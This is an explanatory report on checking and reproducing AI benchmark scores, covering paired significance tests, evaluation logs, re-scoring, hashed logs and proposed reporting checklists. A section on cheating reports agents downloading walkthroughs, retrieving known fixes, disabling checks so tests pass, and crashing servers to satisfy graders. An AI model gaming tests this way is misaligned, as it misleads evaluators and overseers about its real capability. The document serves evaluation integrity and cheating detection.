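Suppose a developer publishes a score of 62% from one run of a 200-item test, and an outsider's run gives 56%. If the outsider knows only the totals, the usual method is to compare the gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a score p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That gives 3.4 points for the developer's score and 3.5 for the outsider's. The standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, so:

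z = 6 / 4.9 ≈ 1.2

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if z is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. This gap falls well short, but that doesn't mean the scores agree. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 3.6 points to a drop of 15.6, so the model could have done as well as before or much worse.

This method also treats the runs as if they had used two different sets of questions. In its comment, Princeton University separates two sources of variation: the model may answer the same question differently each time, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. The second matters for predicting how the model would do on new questions. In a re-run on the same 200 questions, only the first matters because the questions don't change.

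With item-level results, the outsider can remove the second source by comparing the runs item by item. Suppose that the outsider's run lost 20 items that the developer's run got right and gained 8 that it got wrong:

| | Right in the re-run | Wrong in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the published run | 104 | 20 |
| Wrong in the published run | 8 | 68 |

The totals are still 124 and 112 correct answers, or 62% and 56%. But 172 items had the same result both times and contribute nothing to the gap. If only chance separated the runs, each of the other 28 items would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, measures how far the split is from even:

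z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) ≈ 2.3

Chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time, or just under 4% by an exact calculation. This is reasonable evidence that something else lowered the score, such as a different model, harness or setting. The 20 lost items are the obvious place to look for the cause. If most of the responses to them were cut off at the output limit, for example, the limit is the likely explanation.

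Item-level results can also weaken the case for a real difference. If the re-run had lost 60 items and gained 48, the totals would be the same, but z would be only 12/√108, or about 1.2. With that many items changing in both directions, a gap of 12 could easily be due to chance.

The number of runs determines how small a difference anyone can detect. Suppose that 28 of the 200 items, or 14%, typically change between two runs by chance, which is within the range that Rabanser and colleagues' results imply for agents. Two single runs then have to differ by about 5.2 points for the difference to be significant. If the developer and the outsider each average four runs, 2.6 points is enough. If the developer ran the test only once, the threshold can't fall below about 3.7 points, however many times the outsider repeats it, because the published score still contains the chance variation of a single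 run. The developer therefore has to publish its number of runs, and preferably the score from each one.

To conclude that two scores agree, an outsider should choose a tolerance before starting. With a tolerance of 3 points, the scores agree if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within 3 points of zero. If both sides average four runs and the averages differ by 0.3 points, the interval runs from −2.3 to 2.9 points, so the scores agree. The 62% and 56% in the first example fail this test, even though the totals alone showed no significant difference. Someone who re-runs 20 evaluations should expect about one to differ significantly by chance, so one such difference among many is weak evidence against a developer.

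The number of runs and the item-level results are therefore more useful to an outsider than a sampling seed. For GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, a published sampling seed would probably not reproduce even one answer. A file listing each item's number and whether the model passed it on each run would let an outsider do every calculation in this example, and a developer could publish it without revealing the questions. Seeds that choose or shuffle the items are still useful, because a paired test works only if both runs used the same items.

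## Full logs and what they let outsiders check

A file of passes and failures can show that a re-run passed 20 fewer items than the original, but an outsider needs the full log to find out why. Even people who can't run the model can use the log to check a score.

### Inside an Inspect log

Inspect writes a log for every task it runs. The file has a header that describes the whole run, followed by a record of each attempt at each item. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the UK AI Security Institute's reference page for the format, lists more than a hundred fields. The main ones fall into seven groups:

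| Part of the log | What Inspect records | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name, version, arguments, dataset location, item IDs | Whether two runs used the same items |
| Model | Model name, generation settings, models in other roles | Whether the evaluator used a snapshot or an alias |
| Software | Package versions, code repository and commit | Whether a re-run uses the same code |
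| Limits | Caps on messages, tokens, time and cost per attempt | Whether a re-run gives an agent as much room |
| Attempt | Prompt, correct answer, messages, tool calls, final output | What the model did |
| Scores | Each score and any later edits to it | Whether the grader made a mistake |
| Errors and usage | Errors, retries, the limit that ended an attempt, tokens, time | How many attempts failed for technical reasons |

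Some log fields record details that a list of settings would omit. If the evaluator had uncommitted changes in the code, Inspect marks the commit as "dirty". If someone changes a setting partway through, the log includes the new value, the time and the person responsible. Inspect also records when a different model answered in place of the tested one. OpenAI's HealthBench footnote doesn't give the number of these substitutions.

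According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, one command can turn a log back into a settings file, which another copy of Inspect can use to repeat the run. An outsider still needs the model, the evaluation's code and the dataset.

By default, Inspect saves the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, but evaluators can choose to save them all. Even a complete set of requests doesn't prove that the provider applied every setting, but token counts can help outsiders check. If a model used as many tokens at low effort as at high effort, the effort setting may never have reached the model.

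HELM saves the run's specification, every request and response, the scores for each item and the averages across several files. The lm-evaluation-harness saves the average scores, settings and task versions in a results file, but it saves individual items only if the evaluator turns that option on. Each item's entry then includes the prompt, the raw response, the answer the program extracted and hashes of the question and prompt.

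Any of the three formats is enough to re-score a multiple-choice test. For agents, Inspect's format is more useful because it keeps the whole sequence of messages and tool calls. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents need different infrastructure from models that only answer in text, and introduces its own harness, which logs every model call.

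### Re-scoring without the model

SWE-bench accepts an agent's bug fix, called a patch, if the project's tests pass. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) retested passing patches from the benchmark's public repository. They used GPT-4o to write extra tests, ran these on both the agent's patch and the original human fix, and flagged any differences. Two of the researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

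One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing values in two columns, x and y. The original test removed values from both columns in the same rows. An agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately and passed that test. But when only x was missing a value, the columns had different lengths and the function stopped with an error.

The researchers also repaired the code that SWE-bench used to read test results. In total, they found 345 patches that SWE-bench had wrongly marked as correct, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The corrections changed the rank of 18 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified leaderboard. Writing the tests cost about $1.60 per task, and running them took 300 hours on cloud servers. The researchers didn't have to rerun any agents, but they had to exclude those whose developers had not published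 patches.

Outsiders can also use saved outputs to investigate a question the original evaluators didn't ask. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from Epoch AI's logs, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers judged whether they would add each patch to their project, without knowing who or what had written it.

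The reviewers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. That adjustment matters because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, all of which the projects had once merged. METR also cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers. The SWE-bench scores were correct counts of patches that passed the tests, but they overstated how many were ready to use. One of the five models was the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already retired.

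Logs can also help explain an implausibly low score. Epoch AI lists three older models that scored 13% to 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would give 25%. The models often didn't format their answers as required, so the grader gave those answers no points. An outsider with the saved replies could regrade them under a more lenient rule and see how much of the low score came from formatting.

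### Broken tests, errors and refusals

Kapoor and colleagues searched logs for problems in the tests themselves. They ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, then used a tool called Docent, in which a language model searches the logs for specified behaviors. They checked a sample of Docent's findings by hand.

The most serious fault was in a scaffold from the official repository of TAU-bench, the customer service test. The scaffold puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and some of these were items from the test itself. The researchers discovered this after paying for the runs, and they dropped the scaffold from their results. A reader who saw only the scaffold's name and commit in a list of settings would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

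The instructions for AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions told them to return an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models therefore explained why they were not answering, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that in about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, but a reader can use the log to judge each case. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an article on the UK institute's work, notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering effort would help the agent solve more tasks. If the log shows an agent repeatedly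 misreading a tool's output, making that output clearer might raise the agent's score.

An outsider with the full log can count refusals and calculate the score with or without them. Terminal-Bench reports that most of the remaining errors in version 4.0 are refusals or replies that exceeded the output limit. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 items, fails 25 and refuses 15. Its score is 60% if refusals count as failures and 71% if the evaluator leaves them out. The lower score reflects how useful the model is as released, while the higher one may be closer to what it could do without its safeguards.

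### Cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations

A log can also reveal that a model passed an item without doing the intended work. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, in a way that invalidates the measurement. This includes solution contamination, in which a model finds the solution somewhere it shouldn't have access to, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automated grader without completing the task.

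CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three AI models reviewed each log because there were too many for people to read. Each model received a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, the original score and the intended solution. It reported any suspected cheating with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI counted cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported.

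| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched the web for walkthroughs and answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

In Cybench's hacking challenges, the agent has to find a secret string. In one log, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for text in the right format and submitted the result. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw by sending a request that would trap a server in an endless loop. It instead sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this because it checked only whether the server was down.

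The percentages are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases. They also average over models that behaved differently. All five successful cases of gaming the tests on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini. In one, the model had to fix a bug that made a check fail, and it disabled the check instead. CAISI ran each model once on 498 tasks, so these cases raised o4-mini's score by about one point and left the other four models' scores unchanged.

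Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one Cybench analysis tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none succeeded. These guesses never changed a score, so they were visible only in the logs.

CAISI's rates come from older models and may not be typical of current ones. In Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro, most of Claude Opus 4.8's successes relied on a fix it had retrieved, usually from the public web. The benchmarks differ, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure a trend, but it suggests that cheating can now account for a large part of a score.

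Readers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. CAISI, for example, realized that it had never told models not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) calls the broad category "unearned passes" and reserves "reward-hacking violations" for cases with direct evidence. The log has to show how the agent bypassed or misled the evaluation, that it did so knowingly (unless the act was itself deceptive), and that this affected the grade or was meant to. If the evaluator publishes the logs, readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

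Developers can do this kind of review on their own runs. For *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developer Poolside removed leaked solutions from its test environments, then had an AI judge search all its evaluation runs for known ways of cheating. After some manual review, Poolside reported no significant cheating. Outsiders would need the logs to check that conclusion.

### Who publishes logs

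Stanford's HELM project has released the raw prompts and model completions since its first results in 2022, and readers can browse them item by item on its website. Batzner and colleagues needed these item-level results to find the mismatch on Entity Matching.

According to its *Benchmarking Hub update*, Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question. It runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models, producing 3,168 answers per model. Readers can open these runs in Inspect's log viewer after solving a CAPTCHA. Epoch AI withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because of a copyright question. When it described the viewer, it showed FrontierMath logs for only ten public problems. It had also not yet linked each run to an exact code commit, although it published task code "extremely close" to what it had used.

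Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has released the largest of these agent log collections for which a total is available. The 2025 paper covered 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, or about 115,000 per run. HAL now lists 26,597 runs, though the team has paused adding new models. The team encrypts the files to keep them out of training data and publishes the decryption script on the same page. This stops simple scraping programs, but a person who wants to read the logs can still decrypt them.

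Batzner and colleagues have collected results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks in their common format. But the format makes item-level outputs optional, so outsiders may be able to re-score only some of the results.

Some leaderboards, including SWE-bench's, publish logs from the teams that submit results. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that after users discovered that agents could find future bug fixes in a project's saved history, community members reviewed these logs to assess how much this had affected the leaderboard. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation did not specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline.

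Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a log of every passing attempt, and an AI judge checks each one. The maintainers introduced the rule after users found several problems with submissions:

- OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, contained encrypted solutions. The maintainers removed it, and the company apologized.
- QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded the test files to the environment where it was working. The company called this an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit.
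- ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution and put it in the instructions file that it writes for itself. The maintainers changed those scores to zero.

Outsiders can look for undeserved passes using only the logs of passing attempts. They would also need the logs of failed attempts to find correct solutions that the grader rejected, or attempts that failed because of a crash.

Most of these logs come from independent evaluators or leaderboard submissions. Outsiders can't use them to explain a score from a developer's own launch tests, which may have used a different scaffold or an unreleased model. Developers may have reasons to withhold the logs from those tests, such as protecting private test items.

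### What a log can leave out

Commercial providers often return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so an outside evaluator can't save the full text. This makes an agent's intent especially hard to judge. If an agent opens a web page that contains the solution, the full reasoning might show whether it was looking for the answer or for ordinary documentation, but a summary could omit this. The developer can usually see the full reasoning when it tests its own model, so its private log may contain evidence that outsiders can't collect by running the same test.

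The harness may also fail to record some of an agent's actions. The UK institute's changelog for Inspect includes a fix for agent commands that could bypass transcript recording. A log made before the fix could therefore be incomplete even though nobody removed anything from it.

Large logs used to be expensive to store, partly because an agent resends the conversation on every turn. If each of 100 turns adds one message and the harness saves every call in full, it stores 5,050 messages instead of 100. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored repeated messages only once and compressed its log files more tightly. UK AISI reports that these changes made logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, but Inspect logs can still reach several gigabytes.

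Reading the logs is still a lot of work. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, reports an automated analysis of 2,184 of HAL's roughly 25,000 runs, about 9%. At the GPT-5 price Kapoor and colleagues list, $1.25 per million input tokens, one model could read all 2.5 billion tokens for about $3,100. Using three models, as CAISI did, would cost about $9,400. That is much less than the $40,000 spent on the original runs, but people would still have to check what the models flagged.

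A more basic problem is that outsiders see only what the publisher chose to save. An Inspect log gives the planned number of attempts and the number completed without an error, so a reader may notice missing ones. But it doesn't show whether the publisher ran the whole test four times and released only the best result. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, warns of a similar problem within a single run, where a team reports the best of several attempts as if it had made only one.

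The publisher can also edit a log. Inspect's editing function keeps the original score, along with the editor's name and the reason for the edit. But a log is an ordinary data file, so someone could change it with other software without recording the edit.

### Hashed and signed logs

Hashes can expose later changes to a log, as they can for model weights. When a run ends, the evaluator can publish the log's hash, even if the log must stay private. Anyone who later receives the log can check it against the hash. The evaluator can also sign the hash with a private key, so readers can confirm who issued it. A timestamp from an independent service would show that the log existed by a certain date. Inspect's guide to log files doesn't describe a signing feature, but standard tools can sign any file.

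Evaluators can also let auditors check logs from tests whose items must stay secret. The evaluator hashes each item's record separately and publishes the hashes. An auditor then picks items at random and asks for their records. The evaluator can't rewrite a requested record without changing its hash, which would no longer match the published one. Each record should include a long random string before it is hashed. Otherwise, an outsider could work out a short record, such as "item 12, answer C, correct", by hashing every possible answer and comparing the results with the published hashes.

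A valid hash or signature doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with, or that it came from the only run. The evaluator can make extra runs harder to hide by announcing the number of runs in advance and publishing a hash for each one, including any that crash. A missing hash would then show that a run was left out, but the evaluator could still have practiced in secret before the announcement.

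A model provider could also sign every response that its API returns, which would prove that an outside evaluator hadn't invented the model's answers. This wouldn't help when a developer tests its own model, because the same company would hold the signing key and report the score. An independent party would then have to run the test, or supervise it from the start, to rule out invented answers or discarded runs.

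## The minimum lists that have been proposed

An outsider would need a record of everything from the snapshot ID to a hashed log to check every part of a score, and few evaluators would fill in a form that long by hand. Since 2025, several groups have proposed shorter lists for different audiences, though not all of these groups were trying to make re-runs possible.

### Lists for developers' public reports

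STREAM is the proposal aimed most directly at system cards. McCaslin and colleagues, from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and other groups, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and frontier developers. They wrote the standard for chemical and biological benchmarks but think it would be fairly easy to extend to fields such as cybersecurity.

Only one of the six groups of questions in its summary checklist concerns how the developer set up the model. That group covers the exact model version, the active safeguards and the elicitation techniques, which are the prompts, tools and other methods that help a model perform at its best. The developer should describe these techniques "in sufficient detail". The checklist doesn't mention the harness version, the seed or the logs, so a developer using it would have to decide whether sufficient detail includes them.

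Many of the other questions help readers judge what a result means. For example, a report should explain what score would have ruled out a dangerous capability, how well people did on the same test, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. These answers matter for safety decisions but aren't needed to re-run the test.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) covers a much wider range of documents. The draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as NIST AI 300-1, contains templates for describing any AI model or dataset to the public. NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. Using the guidance would be voluntary.

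The draft's most useful rule for a re-run is that a document must give readers enough information to determine whether a given model is the one it describes. Under that rule, Meta would probably have had to explain more clearly which version of Llama 4 Maverick had earned the LMArena score. The draft also has an optional field for a cryptographic signature of the model. Oddly, it requires a version ID for a public dataset but only recommends one for a public model.

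The templates are much weaker on evaluations. The evaluation field is optional in the basic template and only recommended in the more detailed default version, so a document still conforms if that field is empty. Neither version has a field for the harness, the sampling settings, the seed or the logs. A developer could therefore follow the standard without publishing any evaluation details.

However, the draft lets anyone write a "profile", an extension that adds fields and can make them mandatory. An evaluation institute could write one for re-runs. That profile would have to cover more than the model, because the draft deals only with a model's architecture and weights. Amironesei and Dunietz leave out components such as safety classifiers because they consider the documentation of whole AI systems less mature.

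### Guidance for people who run evaluations

NIST has a separate draft for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2, which Princeton's researchers commented on. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at AI developers, AI deployers and third-party evaluators. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

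NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December; its list of recent news from the center that wrote the draft doesn't include one.

That center, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that a September executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November 24 announcement about a draft on another type of evaluation, uses the new name. Older documents still use CAISI.

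*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most detailed list of what to record. The network, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide builds on NIST's draft. Under it, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the commit hash of the code, the inference settings, the prompt templates and the scoring configuration. They should also keep full logs of the tested model and of any model that graded it.

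Most of these are instructions to record or keep information, not to publish it. Reasoning effort is an exception, since the network wants evaluators to report it with the results. An evaluator could follow much of the guide and still give outsiders little more than a score and an effort level.

The guide includes some useful details that the other lists lack, such as a recommendation that evaluators label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. If evaluators published these labels, readers could see whether a score came from the run that the evaluator intended to report.

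The network also warns evaluators not to choose prompts and settings using the same items that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the score. On a 200-item test, the published score would come from only 40 to 60 items. An outsider without the list of those items who ran all 200 would be running a different test.

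The network recommends that evaluators compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. But unless the developer also publishes its settings, evaluators can't easily tell whether the problem lies with the provider or with their own setup. The guide leaves agent tests to other documents, so it has no list for scaffolds or containers.

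ISED Canada's list is for every kind of evaluator, including developers. At a minimum, a report should give the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The settings include the temperature, the prompts and anything else that could affect the score. If a model graded the answers, the report should give that model's version and prompt. Disclosing conflicts of interest doesn't help anyone re-run a test, but with it readers would have learned earlier that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

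SafeLLM4SE, Ortin's reporting standard for research on AI coding tools, is the only one of these lists that includes the seed, and only for providers that support one. It also includes the exact prompts, the date and time, the software versions and the number of tokens generated.

Ortin filled in the form for a real experiment comparing gemini-3.1-flash-lite with qwen2.5-coder:7b, a small open-weight model, on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The experiment ran each model on the whole test at least 30 times, until the 95% confidence interval for its average score was no more than one percentage point wide. Gemini needed 30 runs and averaged 93.4%, while Qwen needed 67 and averaged 82.4%.

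The form has a category for "temperature and other inference parameters", but Ortin's entry gives only the temperature, with no top-p, output limit or reasoning setting. Ortin lists the seed as "unavailable" for both models, although Google's API accepted a seed in 2025. If Ortin, who designed the form, leaves out settings like these, other researchers probably will too.

The token count could partly make up for the missing settings. Gemini generated 2,542,131 tokens for 4,920 solutions, or about 517 per solution. A re-run that averaged 2,000 tokens per solution would probably be using a different reasoning setting, even if the temperature matched.

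### Formats for collecting results

Every Eval Ever, a project by Batzner and colleagues, is a file format for evaluation results. Its converters fill in records from the output of HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, so people don't have to enter the details by hand. Besides the settings and scores, a record can also show whether the developer, a third party or both together ran the test.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about benchmarks and models to produce summaries for different readers. To decide what a good report should contain, it reviews 52 papers and extracts 730 recommendations, which it sorts into five categories, from the design of the evaluation to its publication. The cards cover only items likely to appear in published material, so they leave out details such as pilot runs.

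Each card breaks down a benchmark's name to show exactly what the score measures. For example, if a report lists a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH", the card shows that this is the model's accuracy on the advanced-math part of MATH-500, within a collection of benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. An outsider who saw only "MATH" could easily run the wrong questions.

The cards also flag results that lack the settings needed for a re-run. This check mainly uses five inputs: temperature, top-p, the output limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. None of them identifies the seed, the hardware or the harness version, so a result could have all five and still be impossible to reproduce. The check could also flag a good report by mistake, because the temperature field may be blank for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't let users set a temperature.

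The way the system matches names may also cause a problem. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as examples of names that different sources use for one model, and they map such variants to a standard identifier. That makes it easier to find all the results for a model. But an alias and a dated snapshot can refer to different weights, so anyone planning a re-run should look up the name in the original record.

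### What the lists include

The table compares five of the proposals. The STREAM column is based on STREAM's summary checklist, and the Evaluation Cards column covers the model's name and the main inputs to the reproducibility check. "Partly" means a proposal covers the element only through a broader phrase, such as STREAM's "elicitation techniques".

| Element | STREAM | International network | ISED Canada | Evaluation Cards | SafeLLM4SE |
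|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standardized name | Yes |
| Harness version | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Prompts | Partly | Yes | Yes | Template | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Seed | No | No | No | No | If supported |
| System fingerprint | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Container and resources | No | Out of scope | No | No | Partly |
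| Grader | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results for each item | One example | In the logs | No | No | No |
| Full logs | No | Keep them | No | No | No |

The lack of item-level results matters more than the missing seeds and fingerprints, which make little difference for models behind an API. None of the five lists calls for publishing the result for every item, and Every Eval Ever makes it optional.

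### How short a minimum should be

The main argument for a short list is that people don't fill in long ones. Reuel and colleagues point out that a new form often repeats work the evaluator has already done for a system card, and that few people have adopted such forms. McCaslin and colleagues add that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing. Amironesei and Dunietz note that a long document is also harder to read and to keep up to date.

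The proposals allow for partial reporting in different ways. STREAM comes with a three-page template and lets scorers distinguish between a minimum level and full credit. NIST AI 300-1 makes most fields in its basic template optional. Reuel and colleagues treat a partly filled card as useful because it still gives readers a structured record.

A report can satisfy a short or flexible list without making a re-run possible. Suppose an evaluator runs MMLU and reports the temperature, top-p, output limit, prompt template and reasoning setting, which are the five main inputs to the Evaluation Cards check. The report still doesn't identify the harness, the program that runs the evaluation. In Hugging Face's tests, the choice of harness alone moved LLaMA-65B's MMLU score by about 15 points. An outsider who used a different harness could therefore get a very different score even after matching every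 reported setting.

Developers may leave even a short list incomplete. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one of the few fields they consider the minimum for reproducibility. But this is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a short list, because most of the evaluators who reported those results weren't trying to follow one.

There is also disagreement about how precise a list should be. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. Ortin's filled-in form shows the risk of too little precision, since an open-ended field for "other" settings is easy to leave mostly empty. Adding two lines to the form, one for the output limit and one for the reasoning setting, would remove the doubt about those settings.

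Much of this disagreement is about the work of filling in a form, and software can do most of it. A one-sentence rule requiring evaluators to publish the header of an Inspect log would give readers dozens of fields. A person would only have to add what the software can't fill in, such as how the tested model relates to the released one or why the evaluator left out some items.

This would be harder for a developer that uses a private harness, because someone would have to write a program to export the same fields. They could then reuse that program for every later model.

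### A worked record

One way to find the minimum is to start with a full record of an evaluation and remove one line at a time. In an invented example, a developer called Northlight tests its model Kestrel 2 on ScriptRepair, an evaluation in which an agent must fix 120 broken data-processing scripts. Kestrel 2 scores 61.5%.

| Field | Entry | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and platform | kestrel-2-2026-10-14, Northlight API | Blocks a re-run |
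| Evaluation code | script-repair, commit 5be91d…, with all tasks, prompts, scaffold code and tests | Blocks a re-run |
| Container and network | sha256:84fa07…, no internet access | Blocks a re-run |
| Effort and output limit | High, 64,000 tokens per reply | Blocks a re-run |
| Limits for each attempt | 2 hours, 3 million tokens | Blocks a re-run |
| Scoring rule | Share of tasks solved in one attempt, average of four runs; refusals count as failures | Blocks a re-run |
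| Harness version | Inspect 0.3.285 | Leaves differences unexplained |
| Memory | 8 GB guaranteed, 16 GB hard limit | Leaves differences unexplained |
| Dates | November 3–5, 2026 | Leaves differences unexplained |
| Safeguards | Standard; 2 refusals in 480 attempts | Leaves differences unexplained |
| Score of each run | 60.8%, 62.5%, 60.0%, 62.5% | Leaves differences unexplained |
| Item results and logs | 480 records, published with their hashes | Leaves differences unexplained |
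| System fingerprint | fp_3c90…, the same throughout | Prevents exact replay |
| Sampling seed | 1184 | Prevents exact replay |

A missing field blocks a re-run if the outsider can't run the test without it, or has to guess at something that changes what the test measures. Without the commit, for example, the outsider has no tasks to run. Without the snapshot ID, the outsider would have to request "Kestrel 2" and accept whichever version the provider served. An outsider could build a new container from a description of the tasks, but the agent might then start with different files and software.

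The effort level is a less obvious case, because an outsider could try every level and pick the one whose score came closest to 61.5%. With five levels, that would cost roughly five times as much as one re-run. It would also defeat the purpose, because the outsider would choose the setting using the same published score the re-run is meant to check.

Without the scoring rule, the outsider could run the agent but wouldn't know what to compare. If 61.5% were a pass@4 score, a re-run that counted single attempts might make it look as if an honest developer had exaggerated.

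Without the memory line, the outsider can still run the test, but might reasonably give each container a hard limit of 8 GB. Suppose four runs under this limit produce 259 successes in 480 attempts (54.0%), compared with Northlight's 295 (61.5%). Northlight's own four scores lie within 2.5 points of each other, so the 7.5-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The item-level results then show that all 36 lost successes come from nine tasks, which Northlight's agent solved in all four runs and the outsider's agent never solved. In Northlight's logs, the agent begins each of these tasks by installing a large software package, and in the outsider's logs, the container runs out of memory at that step. The outsider can raise the memory limit and rerun only those nine tasks to see whether the gap disappears.

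If the item results and logs were also missing, the outsider would not know why the two scores differed. The harness might have changed, the provider might have altered its servers since November, or the containers might have been too small. Testing each possibility would require paying for more full runs. A missing setting matters less when the developer publishes its logs, because outsiders can often work out the setting from them.

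The sampling seed matters only to someone who wants to reproduce the exact text, and even with a matching fingerprint it wouldn't guarantee that. If the outsider's run returned the same fingerprint, a change in the serving configuration would be a less likely cause of the lower score.

Other evaluations would need a different sorting. If Northlight had used a seed to pick the 120 tasks from a larger set, losing that seed would block a re-run unless the developer had published a list of the tasks. If Kestrel 2 had downloadable weights, an outsider could aim for an exact replay, and the record would need to specify the serving program, the GPU and the sampling seed.

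Re-running a question-and-answer test with no tools requires only four items: the model, the evaluation code, the effort and output limit, and the scoring rule. The container and the limits for each attempt don't apply. The international network's guide and SafeLLM4SE both cover all four items, but the network mostly tells evaluators to keep this information, and Ortin wrote SafeLLM4SE for software engineering research. STREAM is the proposal written for frontier developers' system cards, but its checklist explicitly names only the model version and the scoring method.

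## What developers publish and what the law requires

Re-running a plain question-and-answer test requires only four items, which a developer could publish in a few lines. Reuel and colleagues checked a handful of fields across tens of thousands of scores to see how often evaluators publish such details. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, read three system cards closely. Both studies found large gaps, though the larger study's results are harder to interpret than its headline figure suggests.

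### The Evaluation Cards audit

The audit by Reuel and colleagues covers 101,955 results from 30 organizations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers grouped these results by model, benchmark and metric, which gave them 50,461 combinations to check.

For an ordinary test, they required only the temperature and the output limit. For an agent test, they also required the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A combination failed if any required field was empty.

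| Field | Combinations without it |
|---|---|
| Output limit | 95.6% |
| Temperature | 93.9% |
| Evaluation plan (agent tests only) | 100% |
| Limits on the run (agent tests only) | 100% |
| At least one required field | 96.5% |

Only 1,763 combinations had everything, and even those may lack the prompt or the seed.

The researchers also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which the collection held results from both. On average, the developers' rows filled 0.0% of the basic fields, and even the outside evaluators' rows filled only 16.6%. Both results in each pair are for the same model and benchmark, so the difference can't be due to developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

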